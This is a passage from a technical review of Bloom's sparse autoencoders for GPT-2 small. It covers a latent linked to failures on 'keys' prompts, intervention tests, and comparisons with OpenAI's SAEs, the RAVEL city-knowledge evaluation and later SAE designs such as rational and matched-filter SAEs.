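| Any of the other seven objects | 19 | 236 |
| Latent 17491 is active | 42 | 3 |

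The latent detects the word "keys". In a sentence that ends with "gave the keys to", the last three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average includes the object. According to the published averages, the latent's strength when active is about 14.9 on wrong answers and 14.5 on right ones. There are only three right answers, but there is no sign that a stronger activation makes a mistake more likely.

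The researchers also trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of failure. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Latent 17491 | 0.839 |
| Top 10 latents | 0.837 |
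| Top 100 latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| The original 768 numbers | 0.929 |

A simple yes-or-no check for the word "keys" catches 42 of 61 failures (69 per cent) and correctly passes 236 of 239 successes (99 per cent). We can calculate its AUC by averaging the two rates, which gives 0.838, so the latent predicts failure no better than the word does. The 768 numbers that the SAE takes as input also predict failure as well as the full dictionary does. The dictionary's advantage here is its labels, which helped the researchers find the cause.

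Most of the other significant latents probably reflect the same word. Without the "keys" prompts, only 5 latents passed instead of 146, but the test was also much weaker because only 19 failures were left.

The effect of the word itself held up across five random sets of prompts, with GPT-2 small failing on 75 to 93 per cent of the "keys" prompts. Latent 17491 came first in only one of the five sets, and the authors treat this as a reason to distrust it. I think this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the latents that came first in the other four sets were all in the original top five, with nearly the same d. Small changes in the prompts would easily reorder them.

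In some of these failures, GPT-2 small may have predicted a word that isn't a name, rather than confusing the two names. Any first word other than the right name counts as a failure, and "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". In those cases, the model could still assign a higher probability to Mary than to John.

### What would show that GPT-2 small uses a latent?

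To test whether latent 17491 causes the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. Accuracy fell from three right answers to two (6.7 to 4.4 per cent), when it should have risen if the latent caused the mistakes.

Removing this one latent does not fix the problem. The paper concludes that the latent is not a "sufficient cause", but removing it tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, we would add it to prompts about a book or a ball and see whether GPT-2 small starts to fail.

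The result also leaves several ways for the model to be using the information. The other latents in the top ten follow almost the same pattern, so removing one may leave the word "keys" easy to detect. Or the damage may happen before layer 8. A more informative test would have these parts:

- **Measure probabilities.** Record the gap in log-probability between the two names. Mary could rise from 0.10 to 0.25 without any change in accuracy if "the" stays at 0.40.
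- **Remove the whole group.** Subtract all the latents that respond to "keys" at once.
- **Use a control.** Subtract an unrelated direction of the same length, to see how much any change of that size matters.
- **Swap the activations directly.** Take the same sentence with "the ball" and copy over its layer-8 activation at the object. If nothing changes, but copying the activation at the last token restores the right name, then earlier blocks had already passed the information along.

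The last test is a useful check because it doesn't use the dictionary. If the swap changes the answer but removing the latents doesn't, the model uses information at that token that those latents don't capture.

The strongest evidence comes from predicting which new answer a change to the activation will produce. A random disturbance can make a model worse, but it would hardly ever turn the answer for Monday into the answer for Thursday. In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues changed the part of the activation that lies in the circle from one day to another, replaced the rest with its average, and checked whether the model now preferred the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

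None of the other four studies did anything comparable with GPT-2 small, although most of them suggest an obvious experiment.

| Finding | Layer | Intervention on GPT-2 small | Possible test of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | 7 | None | Shift the circle while the model continues a list of days |
| Position latents | 0 | None | Change the position latents and see whether attention moves to different tokens |
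| Missing-space latent | 0 | None | Add it to a weekday and see whether the next token changes as it does without the space |
| Groups of similar graphs | 6 | None | Check whether removing latents from the same group has similar effects |
| "Keys" latent | 8 | Removed one latent | Remove the whole group, or add it to other prompts |

A successful intervention would show that a direction matters to GPT-2 small, but not that another dictionary would contain the same latent. *Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching* cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same layer can learn considerably different latents when only the random starting weights differ. Bloom trained one SAE per layer. The calendar order and the trouble with "keys" would probably still appear after a second training run, since similar circles appear in other models and the "keys" failures don't depend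 on an SAE. The latent that marks a missing space and the number of latents for position could easily change.

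## How does it compare with other dictionaries for the same model?

OpenAI's June 2024 dictionaries probably describe GPT-2 small better than Bloom's do, at least by the usual scores. At one point in the model where both sets have an SAE with published figures, OpenAI's uses about half as many latents per token and raises the model's loss by a quarter less. Two papers from 2026 also report improvements over Bloom's SAEs. Bloom's SAEs scored very low on a 2024 test about facts on cities, but the test may have fed them vectors from the wrong place.

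### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should use SAEs that reconstruct the same vectors. Bloom's layer-7 SAE reconstructs the input to block 7, which is the output of block 6, so its counterpart in OpenAI's set is the layer-6 SAE.

The dictionaries being compared should also have a similar L0, because every extra active latent makes reconstruction easier. Yin and colleagues scored SAEs for Pythia-160m, another small language model. Among TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, the one with 20 active latents raised the model's loss by 0.353, and the one with 80 raised it by 0.154.

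The test texts should be no longer than the training texts of either SAE, which were 128 tokens long for Bloom's set and 64 for OpenAI's.

Finally, the errors should be in the same units. OpenAI's SAEs take vectors after layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each one so that its 768 numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An earlier version of Yin and colleagues' paper gives the squared error of OpenAI's layer-6 SAE as 0.067, and the current version gives 0.294. Both figures are probably right, because 0.067 is 6.7 per cent of a variance of 1, and 0.294 is about 6.8 per cent of the variance at that point in the model, calculated from Bloom's layer-7 figures. Comparing 0.067 with the 0.299 of Bloom's layer-7 SAE would make OpenAI's SAE seem more than four times as accurate, when the two are about equal.

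The current version of the paper gives figures for both Bloom's and OpenAI's SAEs, all on OpenWebText. It compares OpenAI's SAE with Bloom's layer-6 SAE, which is one block too early, but it also lists figures for all twelve of Bloom's layers, including the correct match.

| Input to block 7 | Bloom | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 24,576 | 32,768 |
| L0 | 59 | 32 |
| Squared error | 0.299 | 0.294 |
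| Rise in loss | 0.153 | 0.114 |
| KL divergence | 0.178 | 0.134 |

OpenAI's dictionary is a third larger, but this probably explains little of its lead. On Pythia, quadrupling the size of a TopK dictionary at an L0 of 40 lowered the rise in loss by 28 per cent, so a third more latents might lower it by 6 or 7 per cent. The difference here is 25 per cent, with far fewer latents active in OpenAI's dictionary. If the test texts were 128 tokens long, as they were for Bloom's SAEs, they were also longer than the texts OpenAI trained on.

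### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

Reconstruction scores don't measure whether an SAE's latents divide up the model's knowledge in a useful way. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* by asking whether some latents carry the country a city is in and others carry its continent.

The comparison used cities from RAVEL, a benchmark for testing how well methods separate related facts inside a model. It included only the 40 cities that are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 small can name correctly. Even for these cities, each question came after five worked examples, because the model is not very capable.

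One swap works like this, with Paris as the city in the question and Tokyo as the source.

1. Run GPT-2 small on a question about Tokyo and encode its vector at the token "Tokyo".
2. Run it on the same question about Paris and encode its vector at "Paris".
3. Give the chosen "country" latents the values they had for Tokyo, and leave the others at their Paris values.
4. Decode the result, put it in place of the Paris vector and let the remaining blocks run.

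If the chosen latents carry only the country, swapping them should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still in Europe. Swapping the "continent" latents instead should make it say that Paris is in France and in Asia. No real city fits either description, so the model can give both answers only if the two facts are separable.

Forty cities make 1,600 ordered pairs, counting each city with itself. Each pair gave one country swap and one continent swap, for 3,200 swaps in total. Chaudhary and Geiger used 70 per cent of the swaps to choose the latents, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for the test. They split the swaps at random rather than by city, so they never tested the chosen latents on an unfamiliar city.

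Training chose which latents to swap. Each latent had an adjustable number m, and its value after the swap was

(1 − σ(m/T)) × value for Paris + σ(m/T) × value for Tokyo,

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a latent has strength 3 on Paris and 0 on Tokyo, and m is 1. When T is 1, σ is 0.73 and the latent gets a blend of 0.81. When T is 0.1, σ is almost exactly 1 and the latent gets Tokyo's value of 0. Training lowered T gradually, so that each latent ended up either swapped or left alone.

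As a baseline, the researchers applied the same procedure to the 768 numbers of the raw vector, which they call neurons. Their ceiling was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the vector from examples of correct swaps. SAEs are trained without these examples or any other information about the task.

The score is the average of two accuracies, one for the fact that should change and one for the fact that should stay the same. These results are for country swaps. The last column gives the share of the city knowledge that remained when the researchers replaced the vector with its reconstruction and swapped nothing.

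| Layer | Method | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAS | 94% | 93% | 94 | 100% |
| 1 | OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73 | 95% |
| 1 | Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71 | 100% |
| 1 | Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 86% | 33% | 59 | 1% |
| 1 | Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84% | 24% | 54 | 67% |
| 1 | Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43 | 56% |
| 5 | DAS | 98% | 91% | 94 | 100% |
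| 5 | Neurons | 97% | 49% | 73 | 100% |
| 5 | OpenAI SAE | 88% | 53% | 70 | 88% |
| 5 | Bloom SAE | 79% | 48% | 64 | 77% |
| 5 | Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 66% | 22% | 44 | 84% |
| 5 | Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 66% | 22% | 44 | 83% |

Continent swaps gave similar scores. Bloom's SAE scored 45 at layer 1 and 62 at layer 5, compared with 72 at both layers for the neurons and 96 for DAS. With 320 test swaps of each kind, a difference of two or three points could be chance, so OpenAI's SAE and the neurons are roughly level, but Bloom's SAE is clearly behind both.

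### What the scores measure

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the two facts are even more entangled in Bloom's latents than in the neurons. Their figures suggest otherwise, because the neurons may not separate the facts at all.

A method that swaps the whole vector always changes the country correctly, but keeps the continent only when both cities are on the same one. If 46 per cent of the pairs share a continent, it scores (100 + 46)/2 = 73. Swapping neurons worked almost exactly this way. For country swaps at layer 1, training swapped 89 per cent of the neurons and kept the continent in 46 per cent of cases. For continent swaps, it swapped only 12 per cent of them, which kept the country in 97 per cent of cases and got the continent right in 48 per cent, about what swapping nothing would give. So a score near 73 is probably the floor for any method that leaves the model's knowledge intact,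 and OpenAI's SAE didn't score above it either.

Bloom's SAE fell below this floor because its reconstructions lost facts. Chaudhary and Geiger evidently ran the model on the decoded vector without adding back what the SAE had missed. Had they added it back, training could have resulted in swapping nothing, which would have left the model undisturbed and scored about 73. At layer 5, Bloom's SAE kept the continent about as often as the neurons did (48 per cent against 49). Nearly all of the gap came from the country, where the SAE scored 79 per cent and the neurons 97. Reconstruction alone lost about a quarter of the knowledge, enough to explain that gap.

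A cleaner test would add the SAE's reconstruction error back after each swap, so that only the swapped latents change the vector. This would show whether Bloom's latents separate countries from continents, which can't be determined from the published scores. DAS shows that the two facts lie along separable directions, so a dictionary could in principle have learned them.

### Did the test use the right layer?

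The low scores may also come from a mismatch between the SAE and the vectors. Chaudhary and Geiger describe their vectors as coming from the residual stream after each block, so their layer 1 is the output of block 1, which matches Bloom's layer-2 SAE. Anyone who loaded Bloom's layer-1 SAE would have applied it one block too late.

The layer numbers are easy to misread. In the sample code of *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the early guide to Bloom's library, the user types a layer number and the code inserts it into a file name that contains "hook_resid_pre". A user who types 5 for "layer 5" therefore gets the SAE for the input to block 5. The folders in jbloom's reformatted copy use the same numbering.

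Yin and colleagues seem to have made this mistake themselves. In the earlier version of their paper, they report taking GPT-2 small's vectors at the output of block 6, and they test Bloom's layer-6 SAE there. In the current version, they test the same SAE at the input to block 6.

| Version | Where the vectors came from | L0 | Squared error | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Output of block 6 | 51.4 | 0.597 | 0.180 |
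| Current | Input to block 6 | 51 | 0.214 | 0.142 |

The squared error is nearly three times as large in the earlier version. Some of the difference may come from the test text, since the first test mixed OpenWebText with the Pile. L0 hardly changed, so a user who checked only sparsity would not have noticed anything wrong.

The city test results also suggest a problem. Bloom's SAE has squared errors of 551 at layer 1 and 937 at layer 5, summed over the 768 numbers. Yin and colleagues' averages, converted to sums, give errors of about 30 and 164 for the correct SAEs (layers 2 and 6) on ordinary web text. The errors on city names are about 18 and 6 times as large. Prompt length is unlikely to be the reason, since six short sentences about cities come to roughly 60 tokens.

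City names could simply be hard to reconstruct. The error of OpenAI's SAEs also roughly tripled, from about 226 on web text to 644 at layer 5 of the city test, though the web-text figure is for the SAE one block later. But Bloom's and OpenAI's SAEs have almost equal errors on web text at the input to block 7, while in the city test Bloom's error is 1.5 times OpenAI's at layer 5 and 3.6 times at layer 1. An off-by-one load would produce a gap like this, and some weakness of Bloom's SAEs on names might too.

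The paper's tables also contain at least one puzzle unrelated to Bloom. One of Apollo's SAEs kept only 1 per cent of the model's city knowledge at layer 1, yet the model gave the right new country in 86 per cent of swaps made through it, which shouldn't happen if the reconstruction destroys that knowledge. The two Apollo SAEs also have the same pair of reconstruction errors for continent questions at both layers, 2,576 and 2,318, which looks like a copying mistake.

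The main text of the paper doesn't name the file or hook point for Bloom's SAE, so it doesn't establish whether the test used the right layer. Chaudhary has published the official code as SAE-Ravel, and the name of the weights file it loads should show which layer was used. If the layer was wrong, correcting it would probably raise the score by preserving more facts, but not necessarily past 73, which would require latents that separate the two facts. Until someone repeats the test with the right hook points, the scores of 43 and 64 are poor evidence against the Bloom release.

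### Replacing the ReLU

Yin and colleagues took Bloom's finished SAEs and tried to improve them. They call the result a rational sparse autoencoder. ReLU has a fixed shape, and they replaced it with a ratio of two polynomials,

r(t) = (a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³) / (1 + b₁t + b₂t²),

whose coefficients training can adjust. Two more adjustable numbers rescale the input and the output, and any negative result still becomes zero. All the latents in a dictionary share the same curve, so the change adds only eight numbers to an SAE that already has 37.8 million.

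A flexible curve could reduce shrinkage. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.5 turned strengths of 3, 1 and 0.4 into 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The curve t³/(t² + 0.25) turns them into 2.92, 0.80 and 0.16. It removes most of the weak latent while costing the strong one very little. (This curve is only an illustration, and the one that training finds may look different.)

To begin the upgrade, the researchers fit the curve's coefficients to ReLU on a grid of points between −1 and 1, minimizing the largest gap between the two. They then copy in Bloom's weights and adjust the curve and the two scales until the new SAE gives nearly the same activations as the old one on real text. Finally, they train everything together, including the encoder and decoder. In the earlier version of the paper, the whole upgrade took 142 seconds for Bloom's layer-6 SAE on a consumer graphics card.

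The current version reports the results for all twelve layers, with L0 held to within 1 per cent of the original.

| Layer | L0 | Rise in loss after upgrade | Change in rise in loss | Change in KL divergence | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.011 | −46.3% | −47.5% | −21.8% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.016 | −16.6% | −11.5% | −18.4% |
| 2 | 19 | 0.036 | −45.7% | −43.4% | −15.0% |
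| 3 | 26 | 0.059 | −63.8% | −55.2% | −4.1% |
| 4 | 34 | 0.073 | −41.1% | −33.9% | −1.8% |
| 5 | 44 | 0.093 | −33.5% | −28.2% | −5.0% |
| 6 | 52 | 0.101 | −28.9% | −25.1% | −3.0% |
| 7 | 59 | 0.103 | −32.2% | −29.8% | −7.4% |
| 8 | 67 | 0.102 | −34.6% | −32.1% | −10.3% |
| 9 | 72 | 0.106 | −34.4% | −31.7% | −12.8% |
| 10 | 55 | 0.143 | −32.3% | −31.2% | −16.0% |
| 11 | 60 | 0.168 | −30.8% | −29.8% | −16.8% |

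Every SAE improved on every measure. The increase in the model's prediction loss typically fell by about a third, and the sum of the twelve increases fell from 1.6 to 1.0.

The upgrade also removes the bump at layer 3. The increase in loss now grows steadily from layer 1 to layer 7, so the bump came from that particular SAE and not from layer 3 of the model itself.

It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the new activation function. The upgraded SAEs also had extra training, which could have corrected some of the errors in Bloom's SAEs even with the ReLU still in place. Giving a ReLU SAE the same extra training would help separate the two effects, but Yin and colleagues' figures for Bloom's SAEs compare only the originals with the upgraded versions.

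Extra training moves the encoder and decoder directions, so a latent can drift away from its description on Neuronpedia. At layer 6, the share of live latents fell from 100 to 92 per cent, as nearly 2,000 latents stopped firing on the test text. Yin and colleagues tested whether the upgrade preserved the information in the latents by training classifiers on them for eight tasks, using Pythia rather than GPT-2 small. The average accuracy was 93.69 per cent before the upgrade and 93.71 per cent after. However, a classifier that uses every latent can do well even if many individual latents have changed their meaning.

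### A new dictionary at layer 7

*Shaped SAEs* trains new dictionaries from scratch and compares them with Bloom's at layer 7. It combines two ideas.

One is to remove directions that have little effect on the model's output. The researchers estimate a matrix J, averaged over many texts, such that a small change δ in the layer-7 vector changes the final vector by about Jδ. They then find perpendicular directions and order them by how much J stretches them. A stretch of 5 means that a nudge of length 1 in that direction moves the final vector by about 5. For GPT-2 small, they keep the 512 directions with the largest stretch and drop the other 256. Since J is an average, a dropped direction could still matter in particular texts.

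The other idea is a different kind of SAE, called a matched filter SAE. It passes the residual-stream vector through a learned linear map, takes the dot product of the result with each of its directions, and keeps the 64 largest. It then rebuilds the vector using the same directions and a second linear map. Each direction has length 1, so a latent's strength depends on how well its direction matches the mapped vector. In Bloom's SAEs, encoder directions can have any length and each latent has its own bias, so a latent can fire strongly on a mediocre match just because its encoder direction is long.

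The comparison uses sparse probes, which test how well a text can be classified from a few latents. Suppose the task is to tell book reviews from film reviews. The researchers average each latent's activation over each text, pick the 1 to 32 latents whose averages differ most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier on only those. A dictionary does well if a few of its latents correspond to the distinctions that people care about.

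The new dictionaries beat Bloom's on the 36 tasks of SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but the gains were marginal on a broader collection of 113 datasets. The paper shows the GPT-2 accuracies only as curves in a figure, so it's hard to tell exactly how large the lead is. It also compares the GPT-2 dictionaries only with other SAEs, not with a probe on the raw 768 activation values, so we can't tell whether either dictionary makes the distinctions easier to find than they already were.

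The comparison is otherwise close to fair. Both dictionaries have 24,576 latents, sit at the same hook point and were trained on 128-token sequences, and the small difference in L0 can't matter much. The new ones even had less training, with 28.7 million tokens against Bloom's 300 million.

The difference in training text is a bigger concern. The new dictionaries were trained on the Pile, which includes GitHub code and European Parliament proceedings, while Bloom's were trained on OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages. Some SAEBench tasks also use GitHub code or those parliamentary proceedings, so the new dictionaries had an advantage on those tasks unrelated to their design. Training a matched filter SAE on OpenWebText would remove that advantage.

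### What beating this baseline shows

Bloom's SAEs combine a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and later designs do much better. Yin and colleagues' results for Pythia-160m show how much the design matters among SAEs that all have 4,096 latents and an L0 between 75 and 80. A JumpReLU SAE sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can remove weak activations without shrinking strong ones.

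| Original design | Rise in loss | Rise in loss after rational upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.526 | 0.276 |
| JumpReLU | 0.221 | 0.219 |
| TopK | 0.222 | 0.206 |

The upgrade nearly halves the damage from the ReLU SAE but hardly helps the other two. Even after the upgrade, the ReLU SAE does more damage than the others did without it. The same pattern appears less strongly in GPT-2 small, where the upgrade reduced the increase in loss by 29 per cent for Bloom's layer-6 SAE and by 16 per cent for OpenAI's TopK SAE. Much of the gain over Bloom's SAEs therefore probably comes from fixing faults that newer designs had already avoided.

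Beating a Bloom SAE is therefore a reasonable first check on a new method, but weak evidence of progress. A comparison with OpenAI's SAE at the same point is more informative. *Shaped SAEs* makes this comparison at layer 8, with the same number of latents and the same L0 as OpenAI's, and reports a lead on SAEBench there too. The result is weaker for Yin and colleagues' upgraded version of Bloom's layer-7 SAE. It raises the loss by 0.103, only slightly less than the 0.114 for OpenAI's unmodified SAE at the same point, and it needs nearly twice as many active latents.
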